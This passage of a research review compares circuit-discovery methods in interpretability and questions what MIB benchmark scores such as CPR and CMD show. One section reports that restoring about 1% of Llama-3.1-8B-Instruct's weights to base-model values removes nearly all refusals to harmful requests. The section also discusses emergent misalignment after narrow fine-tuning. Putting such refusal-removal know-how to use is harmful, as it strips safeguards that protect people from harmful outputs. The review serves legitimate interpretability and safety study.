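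On CMD, the edge-selection entry is better than the organisers' figure for EAP-IG-inputs on three model-task pairs, equal on three and worse on three. All the differences are 0.01 except on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where edge selection has a CMD of 0.45, against 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.09 for plain EAP. Nikankin and colleagues offer no explanation, because they left Llama out of their paper on the grounds that integer programming takes too much compute on large models. The bootstrap filter is a plausible cause. It raised the validation CMD from 0.14 to 0.33 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, and the task has only 110 training questions to resample.

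Path scoring was among the best methods on GPT-2 but little better than random on Qwen-2.5, where random rankings have a CPR of 0.27 or 0.28. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges for a model with many more layers. On GPT-2, a version that simply removed paths had a CPR of only 0.72, against 2.24 for the counterfactual version. As with EAP, the score was higher when the search used the same replacement values as the organisers' evaluation.

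### What kind of progress this was

Apart from path scoring, all the entries started from edge scores that MIB's own code supplied. A method that removes some of the noise in these scores is still useful whatever its rank, because if one edge in eleven changes sign with the sample of prompts, two researchers can get different circuits for the same behaviour by chance. The competition also exposed failures that separate papers might have missed, such as a CMD of 0.45 on Llama-3.1, which readers would not have expected from Nikankin and colleagues' results on smaller models.

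The comparison has large gaps, however. Two of the teams covered only three of the eleven pairs, and Arad and colleagues acknowledge that they did not score compute. The parallel ensemble needs little more than three attribution runs, while the sequential one needs a training run and a search over its settings. They found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric. Some of the differences are also small, given that the private test set for multiple choice has 50 questions.

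The baselines are a more serious problem. Mondorf and colleagues could not reproduce them exactly. Nikankin and colleagues report public-test CPRs for EAP-IG with greedy selection on the indirect-object task of 2.49 in GPT-2 and 5.62 in Gemma-2. The organisers list 1.85 and 3.20 for EAP-IG-inputs. Nikankin's team and the organisers may have assembled their circuits differently from similar scores. These gaps are larger than almost any improvement the competitors reported, so a gain over one team's baseline may not carry over to another's.

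### Later methods that cite MIB in their favour

By 2026, researchers were using CPR and CMD to justify new methods outside the competition. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), for example, reports scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG. Researchers have also supported RelP and second-order corrections with MIB scores, along with other evidence.

When computing gradients, RelP treats a model's attention patterns, its normalisation factors and part of each MLP block's gating as constants. The resulting network is mostly linear, so one backward pass is enough, compared with ten for the integrated gradients baseline in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The paper calls RelP the best-performing attribution method on MIB, but the evidence is limited to CMD on Llama-3.1, where the best of several RelP variants averages 0.08, the same as plain EAP.

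The results outside MIB are more informative. On a test of subject-verb agreement ("The parents are", not "is"), RelP found about 200 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1 that were enough to preserve the model's preference almost perfectly. Ablating only those neurons almost eliminated that preference. MIB has no equivalent of this second test. The paper also traces how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppressing a small group of neurons associated with Texas made the model name the capital of a different state. This is evidence about what the neurons do, which a faithfulness curve can't provide, although the researchers chose the 23 neurons in their diagram by hand from 257 candidates.

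Zhang and Wang correct attribution patching by estimating how the slope changes along the way from the original activation to the counterfactual one. If g is the gradient, δ the change in activation and H the matrix of second derivatives, their estimate is

g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The first term is ordinary attribution patching. The second term can overshoot when δ is large. On the indirect-object task in the model Pythia-410M, adding it raised the average error for the five most important components from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one brought the error down to 18%.

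They tested the five-step version on MIB's public test sets for six model-task pairs, none of which included Llama. This version had a higher CPR and a lower CMD than both EAP and EAP-IG-inputs on five of the six. The exception was indirect object identification in Gemma-2, where its CPR was 2.15, compared with 3.29 for EAP-IG-inputs.

Zhang and Wang also compared their estimates with exact patching. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, the five-step correction cut the error for the top five components from 18% to 3%. On a task where GPT-2 must produce a number larger than one in the prompt, the correction raised the share of the five most important heads that were correctly identified from 70% to 83%. These tests don't depend on MIB's scoring, but they treat exact patching of one component at a time as the correct answer, and backup heads can make that ranking misleading.

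Zhang and Wang's comparison with another method, GIM, suggests that accurate estimates and high benchmark scores are partly separate goals. GIM's developers designed it for the kind of edge-level faithfulness that MIB measures. When Zhang and Wang used it to estimate the effects of individual heads, it did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

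## Matryoshka attribution, a method trained on the benchmark's own measure

If a method can estimate single components badly and still score well on MIB, a developer may as well skip the estimates and train for the score. Matryoshka attribution, published by Arora and colleagues in September 2026, comes close to doing that. It is a mask-learning method, but it learns one ranking for all circuit sizes at once, and its training increases the same measure that MIB uses to compute faithfulness.

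### How the method learns a ranking

Every edge starts with a score of 0. The method then repeats four steps, 5,000 times for edges or 500 times for whole components.

1. Draw a budget k at random, anywhere from one edge to all but one. Draw a training prompt and its counterfactual.
2. Turn the scores into a mask. An edge with score s keeps a share α = σ(s + c) of its own signal, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant c is the same for every edge, and the method picks it so that the shares add up to k.
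3. Run the model with each edge carrying α times its own signal plus 1 − α times its counterfactual signal.
4. Measure the right answer's lead over the counterfactual answer, and adjust all the scores slightly in the direction that increases it.

Suppose there are only four edges, with scores of 2, 0, 0 and −2. A budget of 2 gives them shares of 0.88, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.12, and a budget of 1 gives them 0.62, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.03. Each edge's share grows with the budget, so the smaller circuits sit inside the larger ones like Russian dolls, which explains the name. Because the shares must add up to the budget k, raising one edge's share lowers others, and edges that reduce the lead fall to the bottom of the ranking. The fixed total also makes the usual penalty on circuit size unnecessary. At evaluation, each edge is either fully in the circuit or out of it.

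The procedure optimises CPR almost directly. Every budget is equally likely, so averaging the lead over budgets gives the area under the curve of lead against circuit size. Faithfulness is the lead shifted and rescaled by two constants that don't depend on the circuit. The only differences are that training uses soft masks and that MIB samples the curve at ten sizes.

Arora and colleagues also prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are a weighted form of integrated gradients, an older method. On MIB's validation sets, with whole components as the units, the average CPR rose from 1.33 with learning switched off to 2.06 after 500 steps and 2.30 after 5,000.

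### What an average of 5.6 means

In September 2026, the edge version ranked first on the official leaderboard. It beat the runner-up on every pair of model and task, by 46% to 343%. Its average CPR was 5.6, whereas circuits that matched the full model at every size would score 0.999.

The full model is the last point on the curve and contributes 0.25 to any score. The remaining 5.35 has to come from the nine circuits, whose weights add up to 0.749, so their average faithfulness is about 7.1. In the invented example, Mary leads by 3.5 in the full model and John leads by 3.5 after every signal is swapped, so a circuit with f = 7.1 would give Mary a lead of about 46. In the model's output, a lead of 3.5 makes Mary 33 times as likely as John, while a lead of 46 makes her about 10²⁰ times as likely.

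At least 4.6 of the 5.6 points are therefore overshoot, and so is most of the margin over the runner-up. The runner-up, like practically any ranking, gets at least 0.25 from the area below the line at 1, so Matryoshka can have gained at most 0.75 on it there. At least 2.9 points of the 3.65-point margin must come from above the line.

Such a large lead may come partly from the signals that replace components outside the circuit, as well as from leaving out components that lower the right answer's logit. The replacement signals come from the counterfactual sentence. Two heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right name, so on the counterfactual sentence they would lower John's. If a circuit leaves them out, their replacement signals lower John's logit on the original sentence, and Mary's lead grows. The circuit then gets credit for the effect of signals that the model doesn't produce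 on the original sentence.

High CPR is still a legitimate aim for someone who wants to know which edges help with a task and which hinder it. Matryoshka is evidently very good at sorting edges by their effect on the lead when thousands of other edges change at the same time. But a CPR of 5.6 doesn't mean that a circuit is five times more faithful than the model, or five times closer to the model's mechanism than a circuit with a CPR of 1.

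### Compactness

Arora and colleagues criticise CPR themselves, because of its unlimited logit differences and its emphasis on large circuits. They propose a second score, Compactness, which ignores the size of the lead. Let aᵢ be the share of test prompts on which the right answer comes out ahead when the model keeps only the top kᵢ edges. Then

Compactness = Σ (log kᵢ₊₁ − log kᵢ) · ½(aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁) / (log kₙ − log k₁)

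This is the average of a over circuit sizes, with the sizes on a logarithmic scale. A method that gets every prompt right with at least 1% of the edges, and none with fewer, scores 0.72 on MIB's grid. One that needs 10% scores 0.38, and one that needs the whole model scores 0.05. A lead of 46 counts the same as a lead of 0.1.

The table compares edge-level methods on the validation sets. Edge pruning is the mask-learning method that one of the 2025 teams used in its ensembles. With "logarithmic budgets", Matryoshka draws small budgets much more often, so sizes between 0.1 and 1% come up about as often as sizes between 10 and 100%.

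| Method | Average CPR | Average Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| Edge pruning | 2.53 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka, uniform budgets | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| Matryoshka, logarithmic budgets | 6.29 | 0.92 |
| Matryoshka, logarithmic budgets, plain gradient descent | 5.89 | 0.94 |

The default version of Matryoshka has four times the CPR of EAP-IG-inputs but lower Compactness, and it scores lower on ten of the twelve pairs (Arora and colleagues count addition and subtraction separately). Changing the budgets and the optimiser closes the Compactness gap but lowers CPR modestly. When the units are whole components, the default version scores 0.48 and integrated gradients 0.47.

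Compactness can't register any improvement over EAP-IG-inputs on two of the Llama tasks, where the method already scores 1.00 because even its smallest circuits give the right answer on practically every prompt. Compactness also counts right answers, so it doesn't penalise a circuit that is right where the model is wrong.

Matryoshka's developers trained it with three different losses, using whole components on ten tasks, some from outside MIB. When training maximised the lead, the average CPR was 1.67. With cross-entropy, which rewards a larger lead very little once the right answer is nearly certain, it was 1.26. With a loss based on CMD it was 0.96, about what a curve close to 1 at most sizes would give. Compactness was 0.52 in all three cases. The choice of loss therefore accounted for all of the overshoot, and the extra CPR did not mean that smaller circuits could get the answer right.

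Arora and colleagues also checked the rankings against components that earlier researchers had found by hand. The methods mostly agreed on the important heads for the Mary and John sentence. One exception was a name-mover head in the tenth layer, which Matryoshka ranked high but integrated gradients and even exact patching ranked among the lowest. This counts in Matryoshka's favour, since the head copies the right name to the output.

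In a test on MLP neurons, a high CPR did not indicate that a method had found the neurons already known to be important. The test used four tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (addition, and sums with hours, weekdays and months) for which an earlier study had identified important neurons in one layer. Two older mask-learning methods had a higher CPR than integrated gradients on all four tasks (on weekdays, 5.09 and 3.77 against 1.41), but they ranked the known neurons no better than chance. Matryoshka with suitable optimiser settings ranked them very high, as well as or better than integrated gradients did. With one setting changed, its ranking also fell to chance, although versions with that setting still had a CPR of at least 3.5 on addition, where integrated gradients had 0.99. Compactness was a better guide than CPR, since it put integrated gradients ahead of both older mask-learning methods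 on all four tasks.

### A rival method and three more scores

In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared Matryoshka with their own method, JuntaLearner. Matryoshka patches everything outside the circuit with the goal of keeping the lead high, while JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself with the goal of lowering it.

Matryoshka attribution draws random sets of attention heads, gives them counterfactual values and measures how far the lead falls. Later draws are more likely to include heads from the sets that lower the lead most. The sets shrink in stages, from 142 of the 1,024 heads to 7 on Llama-3.1. A large set can include a head and its backups, which shows their joint effect, and smaller sets help separate the heads that matter from those that were only drawn alongside them. The method can also hold downstream heads at their original values, which put GPT-2's main name movers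 back ahead of their backups. Much of the paper's theory is about this "witness" idea, but using it lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama, and it is off by default for all three models.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that faithfulness shows what a circuit can support, but not whether the intact model depends on it. They add a measure of necessity, which they call kill:

kill(C) = (m(N) − m(N∖C)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

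Here m(N∖C) is the lead after patching only the circuit's heads, and m(∅) is the lead after patching all the heads. Kill is 1 if removing the circuit does as much damage as removing everything, and 0 if backups take over completely.

A circuit could get a high kill score just by containing heads that the model needs for everything. The net score therefore subtracts the damage to other tasks:

net(C) = min(1, kill(C)) − the average of max(0, killⱼ(C)) over the other tasks j

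Suppose that removing a circuit destroys 90% of the lead on indirect objects. On three other tasks it destroys 30%, 10%, and none of the lead, and on a fourth it increases the lead by 20%. The increase counts as zero damage, so the average damage across these four tasks is 10%, and the net score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

They summarise faithfulness, kill and net over circuit sizes with their capped, logarithmic circuit recognition score (CRS). For kill and net, the sizes run from the top head to about the top 25. The next table gives average CRS on fifteen task-model pairs, with five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. All the circuits here consist of attention heads.

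| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, default settings | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP, ranked by signed score | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG, ranked by signed score | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

The top three methods score almost the same on faithfulness. Matryoshka beat JuntaLearner on eight of the fifteen pairs, and its worst result, 0.42, was better than any other method's worst. JuntaLearner won on kill in twelve pairs and on net in thirteen. In one pair Matryoshka's net score was slightly negative, which means that removing its top heads damaged other tasks more than the target. JuntaLearner's only sizeable advantage over exact patching here was speed on the largest model, where it took 14 to 16 minutes for a task that took exact patching 97. Choosing the best settings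 separately for each pair and each score raised its averages to 0.61, 0.67 and 0.54, but picking the best of several dozen runs usually improves a method's scores.

### The comparison on MIB

The two methods were also compared on the public test sets for MIB's twelve pairs, with whole components as the units. JuntaLearner ran once per pair without tuning, and Matryoshka's circuits were the ones its developers had released. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add up 1 − CMD over the twelve pairs, so a perfect total would be 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka 1.0, which correspond to average CMDs of about 0.24 and 0.92. A random ranking gets about 0.75, so by this measure Matryoshka's circuits were further from the model's behaviour than randomly chosen ones.

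The result is roughly what the method's reported CPR implies. In their own tests on the same sets, Arora and colleagues report an average CPR of 2.06 for whole components, and curves with that CPR must have an average CMD of at least 1.06. (The slightly better 0.92 may mean that the released circuits came from a different run.) CMD penalizes the same overshoot that raises CPR. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this overshoot directly by splitting each method's CPR into the area below 1 and the area above it. Most of Matryoshka's lead came from the area above 1, both on MIB and on their own fifteen pairs.

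Matryoshka still does well on MIB once the overshoot is removed. Its average faithfulness curve rises earlier than JuntaLearner's, so its CRS for faithfulness is better, and the critics say that CRS "rightly prefers" it. Capping the score at 1 removes most of the margin but leaves Matryoshka ahead. But on the critics' own fifteen pairs, its average curve started below the others at small sizes.

The CMD comparison also tests Matryoshka's circuits on a measure they weren't trained for, since the released circuits come from a run that maximised the lead. Training for a low CMD would require a different loss, as in Arora and colleagues' experiment with losses, and the comparison doesn't include such a run. MIB would also normally build a separate set of circuits for CMD by ranking edges by absolute score. It is doubtful that this would help Matryoshka, because only the order of its scores has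 meaning. Adding 5 to every score changes none of its masks but does change which scores are furthest from 0.

The critics also have an interest in the outcome, because the training objective of their method, JuntaLearner, is the numerator of kill. JuntaLearner wins most clearly on kill and on net, which is derived from kill. The critics acknowledge this and attribute the uneven results to the two methods training in opposite directions. When Arora and colleagues trained Matryoshka by patching the top-ranked components instead of the rest, it did worse on CPR and Compactness but better on versions of those scores that also patch the top-ranked components. In both papers, each method does best on the test that resembles its training, so a high kill score on its own would be no better evidence of a mechanism than a high CPR.

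Some of the MIB results on kill and net are also limited. They cover only attention heads, and for some multiple-choice and science questions they use as few as 17 pairs of prompts. Neither comparison includes the edge-level circuits that rank first on the leaderboard, so the evidence of overshoot for those circuits is the arithmetic in 5.6.

### Removing refusals by restoring 1% of the weights

Arora and colleagues also tried their method on a practical problem. Meta made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by training a base model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The researchers asked which of the resulting weight changes cause the refusals.

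The procedure keeps the random budgets and the mask, but it ranks small groups of weights, mostly single rows or columns of the model's weight matrices, instead of edges. It moves the selected weights towards their values in the base model rather than using counterfactual signals. At each step the partly restored model answers harmful requests, and a second model rates how helpful the answers are. Reinforcement learning then raises the scores of the weights whose restoration improves the rating.

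The table shows the results of restoring the top 1%. StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench are collections of harmful requests, and a higher number means the model complies more. GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics, and IFEval tests instruction following. Expected Gradients is a variant of integrated gradients that uses the same reward. Abliteration, a standard way of removing refusals, edits out a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing.

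| Version of the model | Weights changed | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 2.6 | 27.1 | 81.0 | 74.7 |
| Matryoshka | 1% | 84.0 | 99.3 | 79.5 | 71.7 |
| Expected Gradients | 1% | 59.5 | 95.8 | 76.5 | 47.5 |
| Abliteration | 27.6% | 68.6 | 96.4 | 81.5 | 76.2 |

Restoring 1% of the weights made the model comply with nearly all the harmful requests while its other abilities stayed about the same. Restoring all of them lowered the StrongREJECT score to about 5, since a base model without special prompting barely follows any instructions. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, restoring 2% raised the score from 4.3 to 75.8, compared with 89.3 for ordinary reinforcement learning, which changed 45% of the weights.

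This is better evidence of usefulness than a CPR score because the outcome is the model's behavior in full answers, the test requests were not in the training set, and the comparison includes methods from outside interpretability. The StrongREJECT figure may be somewhat too high, because the model that rated answers during training belongs to the same benchmark, but SORRY-Bench gives a similar result. Arora and colleagues conclude that a company that openly releases an unprotected base model alongside its safety-trained version makes the protection easier to undo. The risk of someone undoing the protection was already known, since abliteration removes refusals without the base model.

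The experiment provides much less evidence about what MIB measures. It used no circuit from the leaderboard, and its units, intervention and loss were all different, so its success supports the general recipe more than the score of 5.6. Expected Gradients performs far worse than Matryoshka both here and on MIB, but two methods are too few to show that one ranking predicts the other.

The experiment also doesn't test auditing. The team knew which behaviour it wanted to find, and it had the model from before the training, a list of prompts that provoke the behaviour, and a judge to recognise it. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour would have neither the list nor the judge. The ranking doesn't explain how the model produces refusals, either. In the larger model, the chosen weights are concentrated in the second quarter of the layers and in the parts of the attention heads that determine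 what information they pass on, while in the smaller model they show hardly any pattern.

Another experiment comes closer to finding something researchers didn't know. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour elsewhere. For example, a model trained to answer French prompts in German may start answering English prompts in German too, and one trained to give bad medical advice may become misaligned in general conversation. Arora and colleagues ranked the weight changes from sixteen such fine-tuning runs. In some cases, keeping less than 0.1% of the changes preserved the trained behaviour and almost eliminated the side effect. In others, they could not separate the two. When they restored the changes from the bad medical advice to Qwen-2.5 (14 billion parameters) in order of rank, the bad advice and the general misalignment appeared together.

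## Whether the more faithful circuit is the better one

Matryoshka attribution and JuntaLearner each did best on the test that resembled its own training, so we can't tell from their scores which comes closer to the model's mechanism. MIB's InterpBench model allows a better comparison because its makers trained it to contain a known circuit. The methods that recover this circuit often don't have the best faithfulness scores elsewhere.

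### Recovering a known circuit

Mueller and colleagues trained this model to pick out indirect objects using a simplified version of the algorithm in GPT-2 small. The model has six layers with four attention heads each. They score a method's ranking of the model's edges by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.5.

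They tested ten methods. The table sets the AUROC of six of them beside their CMD on the indirect-object task in two other models.

| Method | AUROC, InterpBench | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
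| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Information flow routes makes no interventions and scores an edge by how closely the sender's output resembles the receiver's input. It recovers the true edges as well as EAP-IG-inputs, but its CMD is within 0.1 of a random ranking's on seven of the eleven model-task pairs, and worse than random on three of those. Exact edge patching has the best CMD of any method on GPT-2 and the worst AUROC.

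Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching's results may be uneven because its long runtime forced them to use fewer examples and because it measures each edge on its own. But noise from too few examples would pull the AUROC towards 0.5, and 0.28 is well below that. Reversing the ranking would raise it to 0.72. This is possibly because many true edges got negative scores, which put them at the bottom of the ranking, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

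In the same table, EAP has a much better CMD when it searches with counterfactual replacement values, which the organisers' evaluation also uses, than with mean values. But the mean-value search does slightly better on AUROC, which involves no intervention. The advantage of counterfactual values on the leaderboard may therefore have little to do with finding the right edges.

Across all ten methods, the rankings by AUROC and by CMD on GPT-2 have a correlation of practically zero. Leaving out exact patching raises it to about 0.35. This is still only weak evidence against CMD. The AUROC scores come from one tiny model, and the random ranking scores 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so chance alone can probably move the score by several hundredths. The two measures also come from different models, so a method might recover the InterpBench circuit and genuinely fail in Qwen-2.5. Computing CMD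 in the InterpBench model would give a cleaner comparison, but MIB doesn't report it.

### How often faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

In October 2026, Geng and colleagues published a more controlled comparison. They took pairs of equally sized circuits and asked how often the more faithful one was worse at reproducing the model's answers.

To measure faithfulness, F, they ran each circuit on 100 validation prompts with the rest of the model ablated. They then compared its probabilities for the next word with the intact model's:

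F(S) = −(average of KL(p_M ‖ p_S) over the validation prompts)

Here p_M and p_S are the probabilities from the full model and the circuit, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. F is 0 when the two match perfectly and negative otherwise.

Their measure of behaviour, Q, is the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit gives the same top answer as the intact model, even when that answer is wrong. One task counts valid answers instead. For Q, the team always took the replacement signals from other prompts, a procedure called resampling. For F, they tried resampling, averages and zeros. They call a pair of circuits misranked when F ranks the circuit with the lower Q above the other.

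The first experiment used no discovery method and showed that Q responds to damage to a known circuit. The team started from reference circuits for fourteen tasks. Earlier researchers had worked out four of these circuits by hand in pretrained models, and the other ten came from InterpBench. The team swapped some of each circuit's edges or heads for others from outside it, keeping the size fixed. For the indirect-object circuit of 963 edges, average Q fell from 99% to 95% after 48 swaps, 66% after 193 and 48% after 722.

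Under resampling, F misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits on each of the four pretrained tasks, and between 0.7% and 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. F did much worse with zeros. On a task where GPT-2 must complete a year with a later one, it misranked 53% of the pairs, more than the 50% expected from choosing at random, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher had a Q 26 percentage points lower on average.

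The second experiment used circuits from four real discovery methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC (which removes edges one at a time if the output barely changes), and Edge-SP (which learns a mask). Geng and colleagues ran each method 30 times per task with different prompts, and compared only circuits of the same size from the same method. The table gives the results for the four pretrained tasks. The loss is the average difference in Q, in percentage points, among the misranked pairs.

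| Method | Misranked, resampling | Loss | Misranked, zeros | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 11.8 |

### How much of this is the fault of faithfulness

The losses under resampling are small. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement signals, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of 1.1 points is about three answers out of 300. EAP-IG's circuits averaged a Q of 98% on indirect objects and 99.7% on the task with years, which left little room for one circuit to be much better than another. When two circuits are nearly equal and F and Q are measured on different prompts, their order on F will sometimes be reversed on Q by chance.

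F and Q also measure different things. Suppose the full model gives Mary a probability of 55% and John 45%. Circuit A gives Mary 49% and John 51%, while circuit B gives Mary 95% and John 5%. The KL divergence is 0.007 for A and 0.69 for B, so F ranks A higher. But only B gives the same top answer as the model, so Q ranks B higher. By the study's definition, F misranks the pair, though most people would say A describes the model better.

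Geng and colleagues partly address this by repeating the comparison with two other scores, one based on logits and one on probabilities of the right and wrong answers. Under resampling, each misranked about as many of the discovered circuits as KL did. But across all three kinds of ablation on the pretrained tasks, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in only 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons. The loss was at least five points in 144, fewer than 1% of all comparisons.

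Q is also a score under ablation. When F uses resampling too, both scores come from running the circuit in the same kind of artificial surroundings, so neither measures how the circuit behaves in the intact model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being its mechanism. Their study therefore shows that two ablation-based measures disagree, but other evidence is needed to tell which is right.

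The InterpBench tasks help here because their circuits are known. In one of these models, F with zeros misranked 72% of the pairs that matched the true circuit against an edited copy. The circuits it wrongly preferred agreed with the model 61 points less often on average. This is a failure whether or not one trusts Q, because the team made the edited copies by damaging the true circuit. Under resampling, F misranked only 1% of the same pairs, with an average loss of less than a tenth of a point. The average loss in such comparisons under resampling did not exceed 0.34 points on any of the ten InterpBench tasks.

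Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, describes one way that setting neurons to zero can mislead. Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities, and Yavuz picked out the 12 MLP neurons that mattered most when zeroed. Zeroing them cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did nothing. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they take on other capital questions, the lead hardly changed, because their activations are almost the same on every question. Zeroing them removes a constant signal that later layers rely on, so it damages the answer even though the neurons seem to carry no information about the particular city.

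These results are fairly favorable to MIB's approach, which is a form of resampling because it inserts activations from a paired prompt. The study doesn't compare discovery methods, so it gives no reason to doubt that a method with a CMD of 0.03 beats one with 0.42. However, its results are a reason to ignore differences of 0.01 or 0.02, which are typical near the top of the CMD rankings for the indirect-object task.

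### Restoring the original signals

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to context distortion, the change that ablation makes to the inputs of a circuit's own components. A circuit that is less disrupted by these altered inputs can get a higher F than another circuit, even if it reproduces the model's answers less well.

To test this explanation, the team selected 100 pairs that F misranked on both the validation and the test prompts. The two members of each pair differed in Q by at least half a point, and the average difference was 3.4 points.

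1. Keep both circuits unchanged, and choose a random set of components that receive replacement signals.
2. Give these components the intact model's signals on the connections that the circuits exclude, and leave all other replacements in place.
3. Check whether F now prefers the circuit with the higher original Q on the validation prompts. Try ten random sets at each of five sizes, from 80% of the eligible components down to 5%.
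4. If a set succeeds, check that it also reverses the ranking on the test prompts.

At least one set worked for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring 5% of the components was enough, typically one component and 17 connections.

Strikingly few signals can decide which circuit looks better, but the search had up to 50 chances to reverse each ranking, and the two circuits in a pair were often close. The result would mean more alongside a control that used the same search to try to reverse rankings that were correct to begin with. If it succeeded equally often, the experiment would show only that close rankings are easy to reverse. Restored signals can also carry part of the answer, as Geng and colleagues point out, so a circuit may improve because the signals do work it can't do. They offer the procedure as a diagnosis, not as a better way to score circuits. For the pairs ranked under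 resampling, where 49 of 50 repairs succeeded, the "correct" ranking by Q itself came from the same kind of distorted context.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Asking which of two circuits is closer to the mechanism makes sense only if there is a single mechanism. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that there usually isn't. They learned a mask that selects a circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, then learned another with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both rank the right name higher in every test sentence. They share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. After twenty runs with the penalty, only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them.

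Chen and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that such alternatives must exist. If every edge adds its own contribution to the output, choosing a circuit is like choosing numbers to add up. For example, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both make 5. A model with more than 32,000 edges has an astronomical number of subsets, many of which have nearly the same total. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, these small differences don't change it. Many subsets can therefore produce the right output, but this doesn't mean that the model ordinarily computes its answer in many separate ways.

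These circuits also meet a much looser standard than MIB's. A circuit passes if Mary is more likely than John when every excluded edge is set to zero, however different the probabilities are from the full model's. Chen and colleagues found more agreement between circuits under a stricter standard. The least similar pair shared 34% of their edges when edge pruning had to match the model's whole output distribution, compared with 6% when it only had to get the answer right.

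The 11 common edges alone get more than 90% of the sentences right, and just three of them get 86.7%. These three carry the words through the first MLP block to one head in the eleventh layer, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues' original study found that this head lowers the logits of the names it attends to. With its query and key inputs set to zero, the head presumably attends to all the words about equally, so it would lower the logit of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once. If so, the three-edge circuit gets the right answer by a shortcut that skips most of the algorithm in the original circuit.

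Removing the three edges from the circuits found earlier cut their average accuracy to 52%, about the level of guessing. A new search that excluded those edges found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. Chen and colleagues still consider the edges dispensable, because they found accurate circuits without them after splitting the task by the order of the names. But the right answer is always the first name in one half of the split task and always the second in the other, so a circuit could solve either half by position alone, without detecting which name occurs twice.

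Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from similar observations. They studied a copying task, in which a model that has seen A B C D and then sees A B C again must output D. They used words from four frequency bands and a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. Circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but edges found only for one band also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They infer that the circuits differ because the discovery method selects more or less arbitrarily among interchangeable edges, not because the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

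To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models on a task with two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and one that required a memorised answer. Direct ablations showed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests distinguished them. This control makes the negative result on word frequency more convincing, though it leaves open whether the models treat rare and common words differently within a single component.

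The same study describes an error that hides such differences. Many researchers evaluate a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of each component in it, even if the discovery method chose only one of those edges. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. MIB avoids this error by keeping only the chosen edges in an edge-level circuit and counting all of a component's outgoing edges towards the size of a component-level circuit.

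Different sets of individual neurons can also produce the same effect. Yavuz gave three small models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* that leads through Simba to the answer Scar. Replacing the values of 12 selected neurons with those from a simpler question, whose answer is Simba, usually made the models prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer's lead was small, but in only 4 of 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger leads after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming.

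Two circuits with almost no edges in common can therefore tie for first place on the leaderboard, because CMD and CPR compare only their outputs. A high rank is evidence that a method finds a circuit that can do the task, but it doesn't show that the model has no other way of doing it.

### Tests for circuits that exploit the score

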